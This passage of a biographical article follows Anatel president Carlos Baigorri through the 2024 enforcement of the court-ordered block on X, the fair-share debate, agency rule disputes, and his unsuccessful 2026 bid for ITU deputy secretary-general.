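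This meant that Anatel would be responsible for AI in telecommunications and be part of a system led by another agency. Its staff seem to have adjusted to this. In October 2025, Anatel gave a presentation at a technical college in Belo Horizonte that listed AI among the areas the agency was expanding into, with "ANPD" in brackets beside it (Anatel, 2025).

Anatel continued to work on AI within its own field. In April 2024 it asked for public comments on AI and connectivity, including the risks of using AI in telecom services (Demarest, *ANATEL opens an RFC to discuss the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2024). By September 2025 it planned to make explicit that its inspectors could examine companies' AI systems and the data used to train them (Cortez, *Política Nacional de Data Centers*, 2025). On 5 June 2026 it approved a policy for its own use of AI, which CADE's *Brazil's telecom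 regulator adopts AI governance policy for public-sector use* attributes to IA.lab, Anatel's AI research group.

Bill 2338 then went to the Chamber of Deputies. Lafayette de Andrada, a member of the committee examining it, argued for regulation in *A necessária regulamentação da IA* (June 2025). By December 2025, the Chamber had not voted, and the government had its own bill to establish the national system. Baumert (2025), in *ANPD supports Brazilian government's AI bill, outlines governance plans*, reports that ANPD director Iagê Zendron Miola supported the government's bill.

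### The order to block X

The conflict over X began as a dispute between the Supreme Court and the network's owner, Elon Musk. In August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block the accounts of a senator and other people under investigation. X refused, and Moraes fined it. On 17 August Musk announced that X would close its Brazilian office. Congresso em Foco reports that on 28 August Moraes gave Musk 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil or see the network suspended.

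On 30 August Moraes ordered the block. Baigorri had no part in the decision and could not refuse it. Correio Braziliense (2024) quotes Moraes's reasons, which included repeated and deliberate disobedience of court orders, unpaid fines and an attempt to create a "lawless land" on social networks during that year's municipal elections. Five justices upheld the decision on 2 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Brazil's Supreme Court upholds X ban, Starlink won't comply* (2024). Correio Braziliense's *O X da questão na regulação das redes* (2024) describes the public argument that followed between supporters of the measure and people who saw it as censorship.

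Anatel had to pass the order to the companies that run Brazil's networks. The country has no central point for blocking a site, so each provider had to stop its own customers from reaching X. Some 21,000 companies sold broadband in 2023. Anatel already had a procedure for this, which Baigorri had shown to deputies in November 2023. It kept a database of providers with their contacts and number of connections, sent them notices through its electronic document system, and contacted the largest ones immediately. This made sense because Claro, Vivo and Oi Fibra alone had about 44 per cent of fixed broadband connections in 2024.

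Anatel had developed this procedure for use against pirate television boxes, which decode pay-TV channels illegally. Between February and November 2023 it carried out 29 blocking operations against 1,466 internet addresses, and it set up a laboratory to test blocks before ordering them. Such blocks do not stop all visits. When Anatel helped a cybercrime unit of public prosecutors block pirate sites, visits fell by 26 per cent, although Anatel had not yet used all its improved methods.

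Most providers cut off X over the weekend after the order, but Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, did not. Convergencialatina's *STF blocks Starlink accounts due to conflict with X* (2024) reports that Moraes had frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure payment of X's fines. Baigorri said in a television interview that Starlink had told him it would not carry out the block. MercoPress' *Starlink not banning X in Brazil* (2024) quotes his warning that the company faced "the cancellation of its license".

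The court could order the block and freeze accounts, but Anatel had issued Starlink's licence and could open proceedings to withdraw it. Baigorri would have needed the board's agreement. Starlink had 224,458 fixed broadband connections, only 0.5 per cent of the market, so its refusal to comply barely weakened the block. But withdrawing the licence would have had serious consequences, because many of its customers lived in the North, where alternatives are scarce, and it had contracts with the armed forces and the electoral courts.

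The agency never had to make that choice, because by 4 September Starlink had reversed its position and agreed to block X (Carvalho, 2024, *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*). The warning about the licence may have helped, but the frozen accounts and the court's vote two days earlier also put pressure on the company.

The next day Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Baigorri. Carr (2024) began by recalling a partnership based on reciprocity, the rule of law and both agencies' independence from party politics. But Anatel's independence from the government mattered little here because the order had come from a court.

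On 18 September X became reachable again for many Brazilians because it had begun routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Providers' blocks on X's old addresses no longer worked, and blocking Cloudflare's addresses risked cutting off unrelated sites. X called the return an unintended result of changing its network provider. Anatel said X had shown a "deliberate intention" to disobey the court and that the agency would act against further attempts, according to La Página's *La agencia de telecomunicaciones de Brasil dijo que X incumplió la orden*. Anatel worked with Cloudflare and the telecom companies to restore the block. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after X had complied with his orders and paid its fines.

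The episode supports part of what Baigorri had been telling Congress. Anatel could reach thousands of companies within days, and when X found a way around the block, the agency identified the cause and a partner who could fix it. The court had already decided whether accounts were unlawful and whether a suspension was proportionate, so Anatel did not have to. Bill 2630 would have required a regulator to weigh such questions.

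### Neutral rules for telecom and digital services

In 2025 Baigorri again argued that platforms are network users with duties towards the network, this time in the debate over "fair share". Under this proposal, which telecom operators support, the companies that generate the most traffic, such as video services, would help pay for the networks that carry it. At a Latin American telecom conference in May, he announced a public consultation on the subject for the second half of the year. Convergencialatina's *Anatel to hold a public consultation on Fair Share this year* (2025) reports that he again cited the legal duty to use networks appropriately and said the discussion was about what "appropriate" means for heavy users.

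The duty fits this dispute better than it fitted Bill 2630, because the volume of traffic does affect a network, but it does not settle who should pay. Internet customers already pay their operator to deliver the videos they ask for, so an operator that also charges the video company could be paid twice for the same traffic.

Around October 2025, at the FGV law school's Regulation Week in Rio de Janeiro, he made the argument more broadly. TeleSíntese's *Baigorri vê fronteiras entre telecom e serviços digitais desaparecendo* reports that he saw the line between telecom and digital services disappearing and defended regulatory neutrality and digital sovereignty. Neutrality here means that services that do the same job should face the same rules. Calls over a messaging app and over a mobile network are close substitutes for the caller, but only the mobile operator needs a telecom licence and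 must follow Anatel's consumer rules. Digital sovereignty usually means a country's ability to apply its own laws to digital services, including those run from abroad.

Sovereignty and neutrality can lead to different policies. Sovereignty calls for more control over foreign platforms, while neutrality can be achieved just as well by removing old obligations from telecom operators. Some differences in the rules are also justified, since mobile operators, unlike messaging apps, use scarce public frequencies.

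## Last year in office, the ITU candidacy and the succession, 2025–2026

Baigorri had about sixteen months left at Anatel when the Brazilian government put him forward for deputy secretary-general of the ITU. Convergencialatina's *Baigorri proposed as ITU Deputy Secretary-General by Government* (2025) reported the launch on 24 June 2025, along with Brazil's bid for a seat on the ITU Council, which governs the organisation between its main conferences. The dates fitted well, since his term at Anatel would end on 4 November 2026, member states would vote the following week, and the winner would take office in January 2027.

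### The post and the voting rules

The ITU has five elected officials, whereas most United Nations agencies have one elected head. The five are the secretary-general, the deputy secretary-general and the directors of the bureaux for radio frequencies, technical standards and telecom development. The deputy assists the secretary-general and helps coordinate the three technical sectors. TeleSemana (2026) describes the post as the link between those sectors and the organisation's internal management. Because member states also elect the bureau directors, the deputy probably has to persuade the directors more often than instruct them.

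The vote takes place at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. Each of the 194 member states has one vote, provided it has paid its dues and its delegates carry properly signed credentials. According to the ITU, the ballot is secret and a candidate needs the votes of more than half the delegations present and eligible to vote. If nobody reaches that number, the conference holds a second ballot and, if necessary, a third, both open to all the candidates. Only the top two in the third ballot go on to a fourth. In a close race between several candidates, a few votes in the third ballot can therefore eliminate someone who had been well placed.

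### Brazil's campaign

Brazil's mission in Geneva made the nomination official on 24 November 2025. ITU's *Candidatura al puesto de Vicesecretario General* (2025) contains the diplomatic note, Baigorri's CV and his programme. In the note, the mission reminded other governments that Brazil had sat on the Council since 1947 and had raised its contribution to the ITU's budget from 3 units to 11.

Anatel's campaign leaflet, *Carlos Baigorri*, contains the slogan "Shaping the ITU for an inclusive digital future" and a summary of his career, but no specific promises. The honours it lists include an "Industry Champion" award from an event of the GSMA, the international association of mobile operators.

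Baigorri's role in the 2021 5G auction is disputed, and his CV is more useful on this point than the leaflet. It lists him as rapporteur, the board member who studies a case and proposes a decision to the others, which would make him more than just one of five voters. But the CV is also campaign material, and its figure of more than 20 years of management experience is exaggerated, since he graduated in 2006 and got his first management post in 2012.

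According to the CV, he had also led Brazilian delegations to the ITU's 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference and its 2023 radio conference, and had belonged to its Digital Innovation Board since 2024. As Anatel's president, he had signed 15 cooperation agreements with ministries and regulators abroad.

Most of his five-point programme concerned how the ITU manages its staff and money. He considered some regions underrepresented among the staff and wanted recruitment targets for them. He wanted formulas approved by the member states to replace most discretionary decisions about resources, and suggested tools that would let members follow spending in near real time. He also promised more attention to countries that had taken little part in the ITU's work, and wider use of languages other than English.

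A deputy could not have done much of this alone, because it depended on the secretary-general and the member states. Baigorri seemed aware of this, and described the job as supporting the secretary-general, keeping the secretariat's work coherent and carrying out what members decide. But his programme also implied some criticism of the person he hoped to work for, the American secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who was running unopposed for a second term. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, credits her with making the organisation more transparent and producing a budget surplus. Alexander is a former US official, so this is a friendly assessment, but it suggests that Baigorri was offering to improve something Bogdan-Martin already considered a strength.

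He was more cautious about new technology as a candidate than he had been in Brazil, where he had wanted Anatel to regulate AI. His programme says only that subjects such as AI, quantum computing and online child protection should fit the ITU's existing mandate, and that it should approach them through technical work. Alexander describes a long dispute within the ITU over how much the United Nations should govern the internet, with Russia and China in favour of government control and the United States and its allies against it. Baigorri needed votes from both groups, so he had good reason to avoid the subject.

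### Asking companies to pay for consultants

On 3 June 2026 Anatel published a call for sponsors to fund strategic consultants for Baigorri's ITU campaign. According to *Anatel busca patrocínio do setor para campanha de Baigorri na UIT* (Bucco, 2026), the call was open to companies, unions and associations working directly or indirectly in telecommunications or information technology, and it also addressed broadcasters. Sponsors had 30 days to come forward, and Anatel would accept them in order of arrival.

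Anatel put the cost at R$475,000 and divided it into 19 quotas of R$25,000. A sponsor could buy any number of quotas, so one company could have paid the full cost. Each sponsor would sign a contract with a consultancy that Anatel named, pay the firm directly, and send Anatel a copy of the contract and proof of payment.

Officially, the consultants would support both of Brazil's candidacies, but only Baigorri's needed help. The ITU's list of candidates, *Elections*, showed in May 2026 that only five countries had entered for the nine Council seats reserved for the Americas. Three men, including Baigorri, were already competing for the single post of deputy.

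This was a conflict of interest. Baigorri was still president of the board that regulated much of the sponsors' industry, and companies with cases before it could pay for a campaign that might win him his next job. Because Anatel asked for proof of payment, it would know which companies had contributed and how much each had given. Even a company that wanted nothing in return might worry that Anatel would notice if it didn't contribute.

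Paying the consultancy directly does little about this. It keeps private money out of Anatel's accounts, but the agency still chooses the supplier and its president still benefits. In the arrangement's defence, the call was public, the quotas had a fixed price, and Anatel accepted sponsors in order of arrival, so it could not pick favourites. The candidacy also belonged to the Brazilian state, which had its own reasons to want a Brazilian near the top of the ITU. And R$25,000 is a trivial sum for a large operator, too small to buy a decision worth millions.

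These points make outright corruption unlikely, but the arrangement still looks like a favour. Anatel could have reduced the problem by capping each sponsor's share, excluding companies with cases pending before the board, or having the foreign ministry run the call. It is unclear how the agency answered the concern or whether any sponsor paid.

### The internal rules of September 2026

Two months before Baigorri's term ended, the board adopted new internal rules despite his objections to one of the main provisions. He and the board disagreed about who controls the money that companies commit when they win radio frequencies at auction. Winners often have to finance public projects, such as connecting schools or bringing coverage to small towns. Separate entities carry out the projects, and groups with members from several institutions supervise them. Board members chair some of these groups,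 including one called GAISPI, which Edson Holanda chaired.

The new rules, Resolution 791 of 2 September, give the full board more control over such groups. Those that use Anatel's resources or auction money, or manage other public funds, must now submit their internal rules, annual project reports and accounts to the board for approval. They also need its consent to start additional projects. The board can create and abolish such groups. An exception applies where an auction's rules set a different procedure.

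Queiroz (2026), in *Novo regimento da Anatel atrolepa decreto presidencial e abre confronto com MCOM*, reports that the board voted electronically and finished on 1 September. In this procedure, generally used for urgent or less controversial matters, members record their votes one by one without a meeting. Holanda voted against the text and lost. He argued that a change with such consequences needed a public meeting, and that it might conflict with a 2024 decree by President Lula. The decree lets the Ministry of Communications set how auction commitments are governed and guide the use of any leftover money. The new rules require the board to approve extra projects, which could be paid for with the same money, but neither the decree nor the new rules specify whether the ministry or the board acts first.

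Baigorri's narrower objection was that a general approval requirement could duplicate existing procedures and conflict with arrangements Anatel had already approved for particular projects. The exception for auction rules partly addresses this concern, but it does not cover arrangements Anatel made in other documents. It is less clear how Baigorri voted on the resolution as a whole. Queiroz describes Holanda's as the losing vote and says that Baigorri "also" recorded objections, so Baigorri may have accepted the text while opposing this part of it.

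There was a reasonable case for the change, since a group under a single board member can direct large sums and asking all five members to check its accounts is an ordinary safeguard. Queiroz, who is critical of the new rules, also finds it odd that Anatel waited years to claim this power. The objections to the procedure are harder to answer, because nothing in the dispute suggests the change was urgent enough to justify skipping a public debate. The episode also showed the limits of Baigorri's power as president, since the rest of the board could adopt a provision he disliked.

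### The handover to Alexandre Freire

Baigorri left office because his term expired, as scheduled, on 4 November 2026. The board had already chosen Alexandre Freire to take over the next day as interim president. Freire had been a member since December 2022 and was the board's vice president, according to Telecompaper's *Alexandre Freire steps in as Anatel interim president*. The article mentions Baigorri's ITU candidacy in the same sentence as his replacement, which could give the mistaken impression that he stepped down to campaign.

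Jornal de Brasília's *Anatel formaliza indicação de Alexandre Freire para função de presidente interino* (2026) reported on 29 October that Freire would stay as interim president until a permanent president took office. The vacancy before Baigorri's appointment lasted five months, and any delay this time shortens the successor's term. It is unclear whether the government has chosen a candidate.

### The vote in Doha

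Baigorri therefore went into the ITU election as a former president of Anatel. His two strongest rivals both had experience at the ITU. Adel Darwish of Bahrain had run its regional office for the Arab States since 2020. Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas cited management experience there in the ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Deputy Secretary-General* (2026), dated 1 May. The third rival listed in that document was Bosun Tijani of Nigeria.

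Brazil had filed its papers five months before the Bahamas and nine before Bahrain, whose nomination the ITU posted on 1 September. But Bahrain's Ministry of Transportation and Telecommunications' *Bahrain announces support for Adel Darwish’s candidacy for ITU Deputy Secretary General* (2025) shows that the government had already backed Darwish publicly on 9 July 2025, about two weeks after Brazil launched its campaign.

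Member states re-elected Bogdan-Martin on 12 November and began voting for her deputy the same day. By the next morning the deputy's election was heading to a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026). The counts below for the first three ballots come from the Brazilian telecom news site Teletime, as cited by TeleSemana, not from an ITU record. The limits on Bereaux's vote counts follow from the other figures and the voting rules.

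| Ballot | Date | Baigorri | Darwish | Bereaux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 12 November | 56 | 54 | Not reported |
| Third | 13 November | 51 | 54 | More than 51 |
| Fourth | 13 November | Eliminated | 90 | At most 87 |

The first line shows Baigorri ahead of Darwish, but the two had only 110 votes between them. If about 177 states voted each time, as they did in the last ballot, about 67 votes went to other candidates. If Tijani had withdrawn by then, those votes went to Bereaux, and Baigorri was in second place from the start. If Tijani was still running and took a sizeable share of them, Baigorri may have led. Either way, he was far from the 89 votes needed for a majority of 177.

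Baigorri lost five votes in the third ballot, and TeleSemana reports that some of his support moved to the Bahamas. Darwish kept his 54 votes, which was enough to reach the final. Four more votes would have put Baigorri ahead of him. In the fourth ballot, Darwish gained 36 votes and won with 90 out of 177, one more than he needed.

The secret ballot makes it hard to say why Baigorri lost. Coming from the Americas may have hurt him, because Bereaux, also from the Americas, was competing for the same neighbours' support, and an American had just won the top post. Governments that wanted to spread the senior jobs across regions had a reason to prefer someone from elsewhere. Yet Bereaux had the same disadvantage and still reached the final, which suggests that his experience at the ITU also counted. The other three posts went to candidates from Japan, France and Estonia, leaving Latin America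 and Africa without an elected official in the new leadership.

TeleSemana's report of the result calls Baigorri the president of Anatel, although Freire had by then been running the agency for more than a week. It is unclear what Baigorri has done since the vote. According to his CV, he still holds the permanent specialist's job he won by examination in 2009, so he could stay in public service without the ITU post.
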